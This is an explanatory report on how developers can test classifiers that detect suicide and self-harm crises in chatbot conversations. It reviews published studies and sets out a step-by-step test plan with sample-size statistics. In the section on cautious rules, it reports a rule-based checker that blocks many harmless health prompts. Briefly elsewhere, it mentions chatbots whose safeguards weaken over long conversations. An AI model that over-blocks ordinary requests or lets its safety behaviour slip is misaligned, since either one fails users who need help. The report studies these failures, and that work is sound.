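Conversation datasets can also contain shortcuts. Mishra and colleagues found an extreme one in CoSafe, an existing collection of 1,800 conversations. Every conversation in the class they wanted to detect had three user messages, while every conversation in the comparison class had only one. A program that only counted messages would separate the classes perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.0. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful example scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, and guessing gives 0.5. A developer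 could easily repeat this fault by writing crisis templates as dialogues with several user messages and harmless templates as single questions.

Mishra and colleagues built their own benchmark, in which every conversation has eight user messages and each harmful conversation is paired with a harmless one on the same subject. For its second version, a language model paraphrased material from 139 templates, so the training data is close to templated data. They computed a running score from three signals: how far the conversation has moved from its first subject, how much sensitive information has accumulated, and how much more willing the chatbot has become to comply. A weighted sum of these signals had an AUROC of only about 0.60. A small neural network that learned to combine them did much better, as the last row below shows.

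| Classifier | Synthetic conversations | Conversations with human-written messages |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, 1B | About 1.0 | .695 |
| Qwen3Guard, 0.6B | About 1.0 | .997 |
| Learned running score, trained on synthetic conversations | Not compared here | .919 |

The AUROC of .919 on the human-written test set is weak evidence that template-based training works, because a classifier could score well by recognising the source of each conversation. The 750 harmful conversations came from people who were deliberately trying to get a chatbot to misbehave, while the 222 harmless ones came from ShareGPT, a collection of ChatGPT conversations that users had shared.

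Llama Guard 3 did as well as Qwen3Guard on the synthetic conversations, so a developer who tested only on those would have had no reason to prefer either model. But Llama Guard 3 ranked a harmful conversation above a harmless one only about 70% of the time on the human-written conversations.

Format may explain part of such failures. In *UNIGUARD*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) argue that guardrails trained on single prompts or replies become unreliable when the same harm appears in a conversation or an AI agent's action log. They took 1,000 cases from publicly available safety datasets, had a language model rewrite them in several formats, including conversations, and trained a small guardrail to treat all versions of a case alike. The guardrail's F1 rose by an average of 45 points on three benchmarks with unfamiliar formats. Those benchmarks cover agent logs and custom policies, not ordinary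 chats, so the gain for crisis conversations is unknown.

Pham and colleagues also measured calibration, the match between a classifier's confidence and how often it is right. For every public guardrail they tested, the gap between the two averaged more than 30 percentage points on at least one unfamiliar format. A service that sets its threshold on single messages and then feeds in whole dialogues could therefore get far more or far fewer flags than it planned for, even if the classifier still ranked the dialogues well.

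*CompanionSafe* (2026) describes a way to make training examples that show where conversations with companion chatbots, which play a friend or partner, go wrong. A language-model judge identifies the chatbot's first unsafe reply. The dialogue ending at the chatbot's previous reply becomes a safe example, and the dialogue ending at the unsafe reply becomes an unsafe one. The two share nearly all their text, so a classifier can't separate them by subject or style. The unsafe example is always slightly longer than its partner, but lengths overlap across the dataset, so counting turns separates safe from unsafe examples much less well than in CoSafe. The method judges the chatbot's replies, so to use it for crisis detection, a developer would have to cut each dialogue at the user's first recognisable sign of risk instead.

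### Deciding when a conversation becomes a crisis

Finding that point takes judgement, because later messages change how earlier ones look. In *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* (2026), trained annotators read simulated therapy conversations one turn at a time and judged the risk at each turn from the conversation so far, considering intent and escalation as well as keywords. They made 2,346 judgements, about 469 each. Because they worked forwards, their labels are based on the messages a classifier would have had at that turn. Someone who labels the gift of the guitar in the second message after reading the sixth will see more in it than anyone could have seen at the time.

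By contrast, *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (2025) had GPT-5-mini rate each chatbot reply without the earlier conversation, so that its rating of one reply would not influence its rating of the next. This meant it couldn't see how replies built on one another. To compensate, it received a description of the user's circumstances and of how the case was expected to end. No deployed classifier has such a description, so good results with this set-up would not show that judging single messages works in practice.

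Labeling each message by risk level allows a more detailed test than giving the whole conversation a single label. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026) uses 20-turn conversations between simulated users and companion chatbots. A language model rates every user message on a five-step scale: no risk, early signs, suicidal thoughts, planning, or action. The study tests chatbots, but researchers could use the same labels to measure how many messages a classifier needs after the first early sign, and how often it flags the conversation before the user reaches planning. Overall sensitivity doesn't measure these differences in timing, because it counts a flag at the twentieth message the same as one at the fourth.

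The delay matters because chatbots do not reliably notice gradual disclosures themselves. *TherapyProbe* (2026) reports that three mental-health chatbots passed benchmarks that used direct statements of crisis but failed when simulated users revealed suicidal thoughts indirectly over several turns. All six models in a follow-up test failed in the same way. Because the method searches for conversations that go wrong, it cannot show how common these failures are. The program that identified failures also made mistakes, scoring a macro F1 of 0.71 on 150 hand-labelled segments.

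The labelling problem is worse for a developer who wants to train on such conversations. The easiest approach is to give every message the label of its conversation, just as a script gives every sentence the label of its template. In the invented example, this would turn a request for a pasta recipe into a training example of suicidal crisis.

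## Crisis detection on simulated messages and in a deployed service

Two companies have published detailed results for very different crisis classifiers. Verily, a health-technology company, tested a prompted language model on messages written by other language models. Slingshot AI, which makes the mental-health chatbot Ash, trained a classifier on real usage and then searched 20,000 user sessions for cases the classifier had missed. Neither company used hand-written templates, but Verily's results show that testing on artificial messages can easily make a classifier look better than it is. Slingshot's results give an idea of how many people a classifier can miss even when it is trained on real data.

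### Verily's filter

For *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset for Identifying Mental Health* (2025), Nelson, Wong and colleagues had language models write 1,800 messages, half of them about a crisis. The crisis half has 100 messages each on abuse, neglect, eating disorders, psychosis, self-harm, suicide, substance misuse and violence towards others, and 100 that mix these topics. The other half are ordinary messages to a health service about appointments, insurance bills or test results.

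This is careful work for simulated data. Language errors appear in 56.6% of the crisis messages and 55.3% of the harmless ones, so a classifier can't use them to tell the two apart, as it could with HateCheck's misspellings. Some messages contain slang such as "unalive". Two clinicians labelled every message and agreed almost perfectly (Cohen's kappa of 0.99).

Agreement that high also suggests that the messages were easy to classify. Nelson and colleagues classed 91.1% of the crisis messages as explicit, like "I want to kill myself", and only about 80 of the 900 as ambiguous. A filter that caught every explicit message but missed every ambiguous one would still have had a sensitivity of .911. Verily's filter had a sensitivity of .990 and a specificity of .992, with nine misses and seven false alarms. If all nine misses were ambiguous messages, it missed about 11% of the ambiguous messages.

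The second test used 794 messages about mental health from a public NVIDIA dataset, half of them crisis messages about suicide or self-harm. Nelson and colleagues call these "human data" but also say that none of the study's messages came from real users. The table compares Verily's filter with OpenAI's moderation model and an NVIDIA guardrail.

| Classifier | Simulated set: sensitivity | Simulated set: false-alarm rate | NVIDIA set: sensitivity | NVIDIA set: false-alarm rate |
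|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verily's filter | 99.0% | 0.8% | 98.2% | 14.1% |
| OpenAI's moderation model | 41.9% | 0.1% | 88.2% | 10.1% |
| NVIDIA's guardrail | 75.9% | 24.4% | 90.7% | 11.4% |

Verily's filter caught nearly the same share of crisis messages in both sets, but its false-alarm rate rose from 0.8% on the simulated set to 14.1% on the NVIDIA set. If 2% of messages were crises, that would cut its precision from about 72% to 12%. The rate probably rose because the harmless messages in the NVIDIA set are also about mental health, whereas in the simulated set the filter only had to tell despair from questions about billing. OpenAI's model shows the same pattern. NVIDIA's guardrail raised fewer false alarms on the NVIDIA set, but its training data included messages from that set.

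The sensitivity of OpenAI's model rose from .419 on the simulated set to .882 on the NVIDIA set, more likely because the sets cover different subjects than because the model handles human writing better than simulated writing. The simulated set covers eight types of crisis, including several that the model was never meant to detect, and its sensitivity ranged from .097 for one type to .916 for another. The NVIDIA set covers only suicide and self-harm, for which OpenAI has a category. If the .916 was for one of those two, the model did about equally well on both sets. A fair comparison would use only the suicide and self-harm messages from the simulated set, and harmless messages of similar difficulty in both sets.

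Verily's filter is also a prompted model, so its scores don't measure the effect of training on simulated messages. Developers can still fit a prompt to a test set by revising the prompt until the scores improve, and Nelson and colleagues describe the simulated set as their internal evaluation. Both sets contain only standalone messages in English. Eight of the nine authors work for Verily and own equity in it. Nelson and colleagues say the filter needs validation on patient data before a health service relies on it.

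### What Ash's classifier missed

Ash has two independent safeguards. The chat model can detect a risk during the conversation and give the number of a crisis line, such as 988 in the United States. A separate classifier reads the user's messages without access to the chat model's output. Its first stage flags anything that might be relevant, and a slower language model then checks each flag. If that model confirms a suicide risk, the app shows a banner with crisis resources.

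The audit in *Beyond Simulations* covers 10,000 random sessions from September 2025 and 10,000 from December, all from users who had agreed to share their data for research. A language-model judge checked each session four times for signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm, using background from earlier sessions. Two psychologists then read the sessions that the judge had flagged but the classifier hadn't, and a third settled their disagreements.

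| | September | December | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's flags needed, out of four readings | 1 | 3 | |
| Sessions the judge flagged | 576 | 224 | 800 |
| Of these, sessions the classifier also flagged | 300 | 156 | 456 |
| Sessions the psychologists reviewed | 276 | 68 | 344 |
| Sessions with a confirmed risk | 45 | 35 | 80 |
| Of these, sessions where the chat model gave crisis resources | 42 | 35 | 77 |

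The team raised the judge's threshold in December because the September setting had produced more sessions than the psychologists could keep up with.

The classifier missed 80 confirmed cases, so its sensitivity among the sessions that the judge flagged was at most about 85% (456 of 536). The true figure is probably lower, because nobody reviewed the 456 sessions that both systems flagged, and some of those were surely false alarms. In December, the psychologists confirmed a risk in 35 of the 68 sessions they read. The classifier's sensitivity that month was about 70% if the same share of its 156 flags were correct, and 82% if all of them were. The true figure is probably between the two, because a session that both systems flag is more likely to involve a real risk than one that only the judge flags.

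Clinicians also read a random sample of 600 sessions without seeing either system's verdict, and found a risk in six of them. At that rate, about 200 of the 20,000 sessions would contain a risk, and the 80 known misses would be 40% of those. Because this estimate rests on only six cases, the true total could be anywhere from about 75 to 430. The judge flagged all six, which suggests that the audit didn't miss many cases, but the judge's sensitivity could still be as low as 54%.

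These results are hardly comparable with the 99% for Verily's filter, although they look much worse. Ash's users often expressed risk indirectly, and the judge and clinicians assessed whole sessions. Slingshot also didn't train a second classifier on templates or simulated messages for comparison, so the audit can't show how much the real training data helped, only that such data doesn't guarantee a low miss rate.

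### What the chat model caught

In 77 of the 80 sessions that the classifier missed, the chat model gave crisis resources anyway. The other three concerned self-harm. One user wrote an ambiguous "SH" at the end of a session. Another promised to contact a person, but Ash gave no hotline. In the third session, Ash talked the user out of self-harm without mentioning any resources, and the user later left grateful feedback. The audit counts all three as failures.

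*Beyond Simulations* gives two rates for such failures, and both are easy to misread. The first, 0.38%, is three failures divided by the 800 sessions the judge flagged. However, the psychologists found no risk in 264 of those sessions. Dividing the three failures by the 80 sessions the classifier missed gives about 4%.

The other figure is an upper bound of 0.50% on the share of all sessions that end in a failure. None of the 600 randomly chosen sessions did, so the rule of three (3/600) gives this bound with 95% confidence. The bound is low mostly because sessions involving any risk are rare. They made up only about 1% of the total, so a failure rate of 0.50% could mean that half of the users at risk got no resources. The sample included six risky sessions, and even with no failures among them, the failure rate for users at risk could be as high as 39%.

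One of the classifier's misses would have been hard to prevent with any training data, because it involved a private code that one user had explained to Ash. Shapes stood for things such as suicidal thoughts, and colours showed the level of risk. Black meant thinking about it intensely, and red meant being about to act. When the user later wrote only in the code, the classifier missed it, but the chat model recognised the symbols and gave crisis resources. To catch the risk, the classifier would have needed the explanation from earlier in the conversation.

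Outsiders can't check these results because the transcripts are private. Four of the six authors, including the first and last, work for Slingshot, which helped fund the research. The judge's instructions contradicted themselves about whether the classifier had already flagged the session, which may have affected the judge's answers. People who agree to share their conversations may also write differently from those who don't.

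### Company statements about long conversations

A chat model that makes up for what a classifier misses may become less dependable as a conversation goes on. OpenAI said in August 2025 that ChatGPT's safeguards were less reliable in long conversations because parts of the model's safety training could degrade. For example, ChatGPT might suggest a hotline when a user first mentions suicide but, many messages later, give an answer that breaks its rules. In October 2025, the company reported that its latest model was more than 95% reliable in long conversations.

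Both statements are about the chat model's replies, not about a classifier that monitors the user. Neither gives a miss rate for detection, because a chat model can recognise a crisis and still answer badly, or answer kindly without recognising one. In OpenAI's 2026 scheme, a separate model writes safety notes for later conversations, which is closer to a classifier with a memory. Those notes could in principle record something like the private code.

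Bentley (2026) cites OpenAI's figure of about 1.2 million users a week whose messages indicate a suicide plan or intent. A classifier that missed even 1% of these users would miss about 12,000 people a week.

Crisis detection can also fail on explicit messages. Becker's Behavioral Health's *ChatGPT Health missed suicide-crisis alerts in high-risk cases* (2026) describes an independent study of ChatGPT Health, a version of ChatGPT for medical questions that OpenAI launched in January 2026. Researchers at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai tested it on written medical cases, each in 16 variations. Its suicide-crisis alerts appeared inconsistently, even when the user in the case described a specific plan for self-harm. Because the cases were simulated, we can't infer from them how often this happens to real users. The alerts might also depend on a classifier, the chat model or both,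 so a developer can't tell from the result which part to fix.

### A telehealth service before and after launch

The American telehealth company Cerebral tested a crisis detector on real messages before and after launch, and it did better after launch. *Natural language processing system for rapid detection and intervention of mental health* (Swaminathan, López and colleagues, 2023) describes the detector, which was built to find urgent messages among those that patients send to their clinicians. A keyword filter discards any message that contains no terms from a list written by experts. A simple statistical model scores the rest, and crisis specialists read the messages it flags. The team trained the model on 721 real messages, about a third of which were about suicidal or homicidal thoughts, self-harm or domestic violence.

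| | Before launch | After launch (October 2022) |
|---|---|---|
| Messages tested | 481 | 102,471 |
| Prevalence | 33% | 0.5% |
| Sensitivity | 99% | 97.5% |
| False-alarm rate | 88% | 3% |
| Precision | 35% | 66% |
| AUROC | .82 | .975 |

Precision normally falls when crisis messages become rarer, but here it nearly doubled. The keyword filter explains part of this. The 3% false-alarm rate seems to cover only the 9,795 messages that passed the filter, 5.4% of which were crisis messages. Across all traffic, the daily false-alarm rate never exceeded 0.6%.

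The rest of the improvement probably comes from how the team chose its harmless messages. Because crisis messages were rare, the team collected everything patients had written in the seven days before a recorded crisis. The harmless examples therefore came from people who were about to be in crisis, and some were hard to distinguish from crisis messages, such as "I used to want things, now I don't want anything". After launch, most harmless messages were easier to classify, like "Thanks for helping me meet with someone".

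Cerebral's simulated harmless messages were hard to classify, so the false-alarm rate looked far worse than it turned out to be. The opposite seems to have happened with Verily's filter, which had a better false-alarm rate on its easy simulated messages than on harder ones. A developer who fills harmless templates with gardening and piano practice risks getting a misleadingly low rate in the same way.

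To check this explanation, Swaminathan and colleagues randomly removed harmless messages from the October data until crisis messages were as common as before launch, and report that AUROC fell to .82. This check doesn't work, because AUROC doesn't depend on prevalence and removing harmless messages at random shouldn't change it much. Either the removal wasn't random or there is an error in the calculation. The median harmless message in October scored .019, above the threshold of .01, so the system should also have flagged more than half of the harmless messages, not 3%. The service clearly worked well enough for specialists to use, with daily precision between 48% and 85%, but the exact size of the improvement is uncertain.

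The system missed 17 crisis messages. The filter stopped four of these before they reached the model, because the experts' list lacked phrases such as "tired of being alive" and "not exist". Elsewhere, the same paper reports that the filter stopped 28 crisis messages. If that is right, the system caught about 93% of all crisis messages, not 97%. Developers who write crisis templates also rely on a list of phrases, and theirs is unlikely to be better than one that clinicians compiled for a working service.

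With the system in place, the daily median time for specialists to see a crisis message was 8 to 13 minutes, compared with an average of more than nine hours before. Swaminathan and colleagues also cite a classifier at Crisis Text Line that had a sensitivity of 89% and cut the median wait for high-risk texters from eight minutes to three. People eventually read every message in services like these, so a miss causes a delay, whereas a chatbot's user may have nobody else reading.

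### Where experts disagree about a crisis

All of these sensitivities depend on someone's judgement of which messages count as a crisis, and experts often disagree when messages are less clear-cut than Verily's. In *Between Help and Harm*, Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Baidal and colleagues (2025) collected about 239,000 user texts from 12 public datasets and sampled 2,252 of them. The sources include counselling transcripts, support forums and generated conversations, so the sample mixes real and artificial writing. The team discarded the few existing labels because many were wrong.

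Four experts labelled 206 of the texts, choosing between six types of crisis and "no crisis". Their average agreement was .553 on Cohen's kappa, compared with .99 for Verily's two clinicians. Choosing between seven labels is harder than choosing between two, but that probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

GPT-4o-mini, a small model given only a prompt, agreed with the experts at a kappa of .645, which was higher than their agreement with one another. A model can achieve this without detecting crises better than the experts do. If each expert has their own leanings, a model that always picks the most typical label will agree with each of them more than they agree with each other. Kappa also counts confusing self-harm with suicidal thoughts as the same level of disagreement as confusing a crisis with no crisis, so the score doesn't show how many crises the model missed.

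The model then labelled the other 2,046 texts, and Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues used those labels to assess the replies of five chat models. This part of the study therefore tests chatbot responses rather than classifier detection. The chatbots generally coped with explicit disclosures but handled indirect or ambiguous ones poorly.

In therapy, it is often hard to tell someone who is talking about pain from someone who is in danger. *MindGuard* (Farinhas, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2026) argues that general-purpose safeguards often fail to make this distinction. Sword Health, the company behind MindGuard, had clinical experts label each user turn in a set of conversations with the earlier turns in view. The experts were unanimous on 94.4% of turns, which seems close to Verily's result, but they disagreed on more turns (5.6%) than they finally labelled unsafe (3.7%). Krippendorff's alpha,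 which corrects for chance agreement, was only .57.

If experts disagree this much, a sensitivity of .99 means little on ambiguous messages, because one expert scored against another's labels would fall well short of it.

### False alarms from cautious rules

Written rules can make some of these disagreements explicit. In *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules*, Lyu, Wislocki and colleagues (2026) had two doctoral trainees in clinical psychology agree on four rules for chatbot replies. One is that a reply to someone in crisis must include 988 or 911, the American emergency number. The language model Llama 3.3 70B answers factual questions about the exchange, such as whether the user mentions lethal means, and a program applies the rules to the answers. For comparison, the team also gave the model the rules as text and asked it to judge each reply directly. Neither version involved training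 on crisis examples.

The two trainees had labelled 94 of the messages, which came from the 12-dataset collection. The table shows how often each version wrongly required a crisis number and how often it failed to require one that was missing.

| | Rules applied by a program | Model as judge |
|---|---|---|
| False crisis alarms | 39 of 81 (48%) | 23 of 81 (28%) |
| Misses | 2 of 13 | 2 of 13 |

Thirteen cases are too few to compare the misses, but the difference in false alarms is large. A likely cause is the program's rule for uncertain facts, which defaults to the more dangerous answer when the model can't determine whether a fact is true, so an unclear message counts as a crisis.

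A later revision reduced false alarms on the data used to develop it but increased blocking on new data. The trainees narrowed the definition of acute distress, and the team reworded the questions to match. On the labelled messages, the false-alarm rate for signs of crisis fell from 72% to 39%, while sensitivity fell from 94% to 83%. Lyu and colleagues then tried both versions on 500 new health prompts that sound risky but that most guardrail models classify as harmless. The share of replies blocked rose from 6% to 16% with the new wording. The model could no longer classify 56 of the prompts as showing acute distress or not, and the program blocked the replies to all 56.

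The trainees saw these figures and chose to keep the cautious default. Lyu and colleagues don't consider the system ready for users because only 56 of the 500 replies passed unchanged.

The judge made a different kind of mistake. In a larger sample of 294 exchanges, 65 replies already contained 988 or 911, but the judge flagged 55 of them as needing a crisis number. When the team asked the same model whether those 55 replies contained a recognised crisis resource, it identified one in 54. The model could detect the number but misapplied the rule. A developer who saw only the verdicts might think the model had failed to recognise crisis language and collect more examples of it, which would not have fixed the fault.

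## How to test a classifier before deployment

A test plan should begin with tests that are easy to run, such as those on unfamiliar templates, and leave real messages until last. Real crisis messages are scarce, and they become less useful for testing each time a developer uses them, because every fix made after looking at them fits the classifier more closely to those particular messages. If the classifier fails on unfamiliar templates, developers can improve it before using any real messages.

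| Step | Failures it can detect | Failures it cannot detect |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Held-out templates and authors | Memorised patterns, one writer's habits | Expressions that none of the writers thought of |
| 2. Paired spelling changes | Dependence on correct spelling | Slang missing from the training data |
| 3. Results by message length | Weak spots that an average hides | The cause of a weak spot |
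| 4. Native text in each language served | Missing idioms, scripts and mixtures | How often users write that way |
| 5. One target sentence moved through longer texts | Dilution, and text that the classifier never receives | Danger that no single sentence expresses |
| 6. Whole conversations, escalating and harmless | Late or missed detection, and false alarms that build up | Disclosures unlike those in the test |
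| 7. Held-out real messages | Error rates on the service the messages came from | Rare failures, and later changes in how people write |

### Holding out templates and authors

The developer puts each template and all the sentences made from it in either the training set or the test set. A random split of sentences leaves almost no template unseen in training, as the earlier calculation showed. Near-copies such as "I want to [ACTION]" and "I just want to [ACTION]" have to go in the same set. Holding out some of the slot words also helps, because new patterns and new words expose different faults. These invented results show the classifier's sensitivity.

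| | Familiar slot words | New slot words |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar templates | 99% | 71% |
| New templates | 94% | 48% |

This classifier has mostly memorised its word list. It handles a new pattern as long as the sentence contains a phrase from that list. If the 71% and the 94% were swapped, it would be relying on the patterns. A random train-test split would mostly measure the top-left cell.

With only 40 templates, a test set of eight is too small to trust. The developer can divide the templates into five groups of eight and train the classifier five times, each time testing on the group left out, so that every template is used for testing once. The five results aren't independent, because any two runs share three of their four training groups, so a confidence interval that treats them as independent will be too narrow.

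If one person writes all the templates, the held-out ones share that person's habits with the training ones. Several people should therefore write templates without seeing each other's, and the developer should test on each person's templates after training only on the others'. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) gives some idea of how much a writer's habits could matter. Tsatsos trained linear probes on four open language models with XSTest, a set of 450 prompts in which safe and unsafe requests share alarming words, such as killing a Python process and killing a person. AUROC was between .878 and .931 when the test held out whole groups of related prompts, but fell to between .669 and .840 on OR-Bench, a set by other authors.

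The two sets differ in more than who wrote them, so differences in the authors' habits can't account for the whole drop. XSTest's prompts also aren't filled-in templates, although their matched groups make them more like templates than most training data. Even so, a developer who tested only on the held-out groups would have expected the probes to do much better on new material than they did.

Tsatsos also trained a crude classifier that counted short sequences of letters. It reached an AUROC of .728 on XSTest, where the probes scored .15 to .20 higher, and .640 on OR-Bench, where they scored .03 to .20 higher. A developer can add such a baseline in an afternoon. If it does as well as the real classifier on held-out templates, the test gives no evidence that the real classifier has learned more than the wording.

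### Spelling, length and language

Paired spelling changes, as described earlier, need no new labels. The changes should imitate accidental typos.

The developer can also report errors by message length without collecting new messages. This involves sorting the existing test messages into bands, such as one to three words, four to 500, and more than 500, and counting the errors in each. If the test messages are templates, nearly all of them will fall in the middle band, and the developer will see that few or no very short or very long messages have been tested.

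For each language the service offers, native speakers should write messages from a described situation instead of translating English sentences. Given "someone who has stopped answering friends and doesn't want to explain why", the speaker types what that person might type on a phone, in whatever script and mixture of languages comes naturally. Other descriptions should call for harmless uses of the idioms that appear in these messages. A second speaker labels the messages without seeing the descriptions. If a label doesn't match the situation described, the message should go in a separate ambiguous group, because failing to flag it isn't clearly an error.

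A test that covers three languages and three length bands has nine combinations, and each needs dozens of crisis messages to give a useful result. Most developers will have to report results by language and by length separately, and leave some combinations untested, such as very short messages in the third language.

### One sentence in longer and longer texts

To test whether a classifier can detect a crisis sentence inside a longer text, the developer takes 20 crisis sentences that it flags when they stand alone. The developer places each one at the start, in the middle and at the end of harmless texts of 100, 1,000 and 10,000 words, which makes 180 tests. The developer also has to run the harmless texts without the crisis sentences, because otherwise a classifier that flagged every long text would pass. Someone should check that the surrounding text doesn't change the crisis sentence's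 meaning, because a line of dialogue in a short story isn't a disclosure.

The table gives invented results for two classifiers, as the number of sentences flagged out of 20 at the start, middle and end.

| Surrounding text | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| 100 words | 20, 20, 20 | 20, 19, 20 |
| 1,000 words | 20, 0, 0 | 12, 11, 12 |
| 10,000 words | 20, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 1 |

Classifier A never receives the later part of the text. BERT, for example, accepts at most 512 tokens, and the software around such a model often cuts off the rest without warning. Running the classifier on overlapping pieces would fix this but create more chances for a false alarm. Classifier B receives the whole text but dilutes it, so it needs a better way of combining scores. Training either classifier on more templates would do little to fix these problems.

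### Whole conversations

Test conversations work best in pairs that cover the same subjects in the same number of messages. In one conversation, the remarks together indicate a crisis, while in the other they have an innocent explanation, such as a move abroad. Annotators should label each message using only that message and the ones before it.

The developer can then report how many escalating conversations the classifier flagged before the first explicit statement, and how many messages passed between the first recognisable sign and the flag. For harmless conversations, the important figure is the share flagged at any point. If errors are independent, a classifier with a false-alarm rate of 0.5% per message will flag about 18% of harmless 40-message conversations (1 − 0.995⁴⁰).

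### Simulated users as a substitute

Writing hundreds of conversations by hand is slow, so a developer will probably ask a language model to play the user. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026) checked how well this works in VERA-MH, an open-source safety test from the mental-health company Spring Health. One language model plays a user, and another rates how safely a chatbot replied. VERA-MH tests chatbots, not classifiers, but a developer might use similar simulated users to test a classifier.

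Clinicians wrote ten user profiles, each with a level of suicide risk (none, low, high or immediate) and a level of openness about it. Language models played these users in 90 conversations with three general-purpose chatbots. Six clinicians from the company then rated the conversations, with three clinicians rating each one.

Raters largely agreed in their ratings of the chatbots. Krippendorff's alpha was .77 among the clinicians and .81 between the model judge and the clinicians' majority view. The judge was less reliable on the worst replies. Depending on the model used, it identified 77% to 85% of the ratings where the clinicians had found a high potential for harm.

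The simulated users did less well. On a scale from 1 to 5, the clinicians rated them 3.43 for realism as people with mental-health concerns and 2.89 for realism in how they communicated. Some clinicians said they were repetitive, and the team has since made sure that the simulated users remember what they have already said.

The users' levels of risk and openness are a bigger problem for anyone testing a classifier. Clinicians' risk ratings matched the profile 71.6% of the time, and in 53 of the 59 mismatches they saw less risk than the profile specified. If a developer took the labels from the profiles, a classifier that correctly ignored some of these conversations would appear to have missed a crisis. Openness ratings matched only 36.5% of the time, barely better than the roughly one in three expected from guessing among three levels. A developer who requests 30 conversations with guarded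 users therefore can't count on getting them, although the test needs those conversations most. Because the profiles are unreliable labels, clinicians have to label each conversation based on what the models actually wrote.

Ninety conversations from ten profiles also contain much less variety than conversations with 90 people would, and none of the profiles describes anyone under 18. All ten researchers work for Spring Health and hold equity in it. The company has published the conversations and the clinicians' ratings, so a developer can run a classifier on them at almost no cost.

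Simulated messages aren't always easier than real ones. *NodeSyn* (Rashid, Yang and colleagues, 2026) generated questions about self-harm and medical advice from a detailed list of topics and published accounts of real harms. Four chatbots failed on these questions up to five times as often as on questions written by people. The team was trying to provoke failures and measured chatbots' replies, so the results don't show how well a classifier would perform. Still, a classifier's score on simulated messages may be too low or too high, and a developer can't tell which without real messages. Simulated users are therefore useful for finding faults but not for estimating a classifier's miss rate.

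### Getting real messages before launch

In a pilot, a few hundred people use the unfinished service and agree to let staff read what they write. This gives the closest match to real user messages. Some people will hold back because staff may be reading, and few will be in crisis. If 500 people sent 100 messages each, and 0.04% of the messages concerned self-harm, the pilot would produce 20 such messages.

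At the same rate, a million messages from public chat logs such as WildChat would contain about 400 such messages, and the only cost is labelling. But the users in these logs were talking to a general chatbot for many purposes, and some published versions leave out toxic conversations.

Partner services, such as crisis lines and telehealth companies, have far more true cases, often labeled by trained staff. The partner can run the classifier on its own computers and send back only the counts, so no messages leave its systems. But people who text a crisis line have already decided to ask for help, so they probably write more openly than someone who makes a passing remark to a homework chatbot.

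A company that already has some safeguard, even a keyword filter, can run the new classifier beside it, scoring live messages without triggering any automatic action. This tests the classifier on real users' messages, with the content it must detect appearing at its real prevalence. Because the new classifier may find someone at risk whom the old system missed, the company has an obligation to act on its flags, which should go promptly to trained reviewers. Comparing the two systems will show which messages only one of them catches, but not which ones both miss.

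Privacy limits all four routes. Requiring consent changes who is in the sample, so *Beyond Simulations* doesn't estimate missed risk among Ash users who hadn't agreed to share their conversations. Masking names and places protects people, but masking can also remove a clue, such as the date after which someone says they won't need their flat. Someone who knows the writer may still recognise a masked account of a crisis, so few people should read it, and outsiders will seldom be able to check the results.

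Messages from another service still involve a distribution shift, as the OpenAI classifier's poor results on ToxicChat showed. If a classifier fails on these borrowed messages, the developer has good reason to delay the launch. Passing is weaker evidence, so the developer should repeat the test on the service's own messages as soon as there are any.

All of one person's messages should go in the same set, either training or test, or the classifier may rely on recognising the writer's style. The test messages should also be more recent than the training messages, since slang changes.

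### How many crisis messages the test needs

If a classifier catches all *n* crisis messages in a test, the 95% upper bound on its miss rate is about 3/*n*, a result statisticians call the rule of three. The bound is the miss rate *m* at which the chance of catching all *n* messages, (1 − *m*)ⁿ, falls to 5%. To show a miss rate under 5%, a developer therefore needs about 60 crisis messages, and the classifier must catch all of them. The rarer crisis messages are, the more messages someone has to label to find 60.

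| Texts | Prevalence | Texts to label for 60 true cases |
|---|---|---|
| Threatening hate in prompts to OpenAI, 2022 | 0.017% | About 350,000 |
| Self-harm in prompts to OpenAI, 2022 | 0.04% | 150,000 |
| Crisis messages to clinicians at Cerebral, 2022 | 0.5% | 12,000 |
| Sessions with Ash that involved a risk, 2025 | 1% | 6,000 |

These prevalences aren't strictly comparable. The last row counts sessions, which contain many messages. The self-harm category that Markov and colleagues used covers graphic descriptions of self-harm and support for it, so an understated disclosure might not count. Using their other figure for self-harm, 0.09%, would reduce the 150,000 to about 67,000.

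A test that allows no misses will fail many good classifiers. One with a true miss rate of 2% has only a 30% chance of catching all 60 cases (0.98⁶⁰). A larger test can allow one miss in 93 cases, two in 124 or three in 153 and still provide evidence that the true miss rate is under 5%. The classifier with the 2% miss rate would pass the 153-case test about 63% of the time.

The *n* in the formula is the number of true cases, not the size of the whole sample, as in the Ash audit's bound. The cases must also be independent, so 60 messages from six people provide much less evidence than 60 messages from 60 people.

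Wrong labels can badly distort a test of this size. If three of the 60 messages labelled as crises are really harmless, a classifier that makes no mistakes will appear to miss 5% of crises. Markov and colleagues found that checking labels at random was a poor use of time, because nearly all the texts were obviously harmless. Instead, for each category, they checked ten texts that labellers had marked as harmful and ten that the classifier had scored above 0.5. Testers should reread every apparent miss and a sample of the apparent catches. Rereading only the misses would bias the result in the classifier's favour.

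### Finding more cases with fewer labels

Stratified sampling greatly reduces the number of messages that need labelling. The developer divides the messages into groups, or strata, by the classifier's score and labels a larger share of the high-scoring ones. The developer then weights each labelled message by the number of messages it represents. In this invented example, the service has a million messages and flags those that score 0.5 or more.

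| Score | Messages | Labelled | Crisis messages found | Weight | Estimated crisis messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 or more | 2,000 | 500 | 80 | 4 | 320 |
| 0.05 to 0.5 | 18,000 | 1,000 | 4 | 18 | 72 |
| Under 0.05 | 980,000 | 2,000 | 0 | 490 | 0 |

The classifier flags 320 of an estimated 392 crisis messages, so its sensitivity appears to be 82%. The 3,500 labelled messages included 84 cases, whereas a random sample of the same size would have contained one or two.

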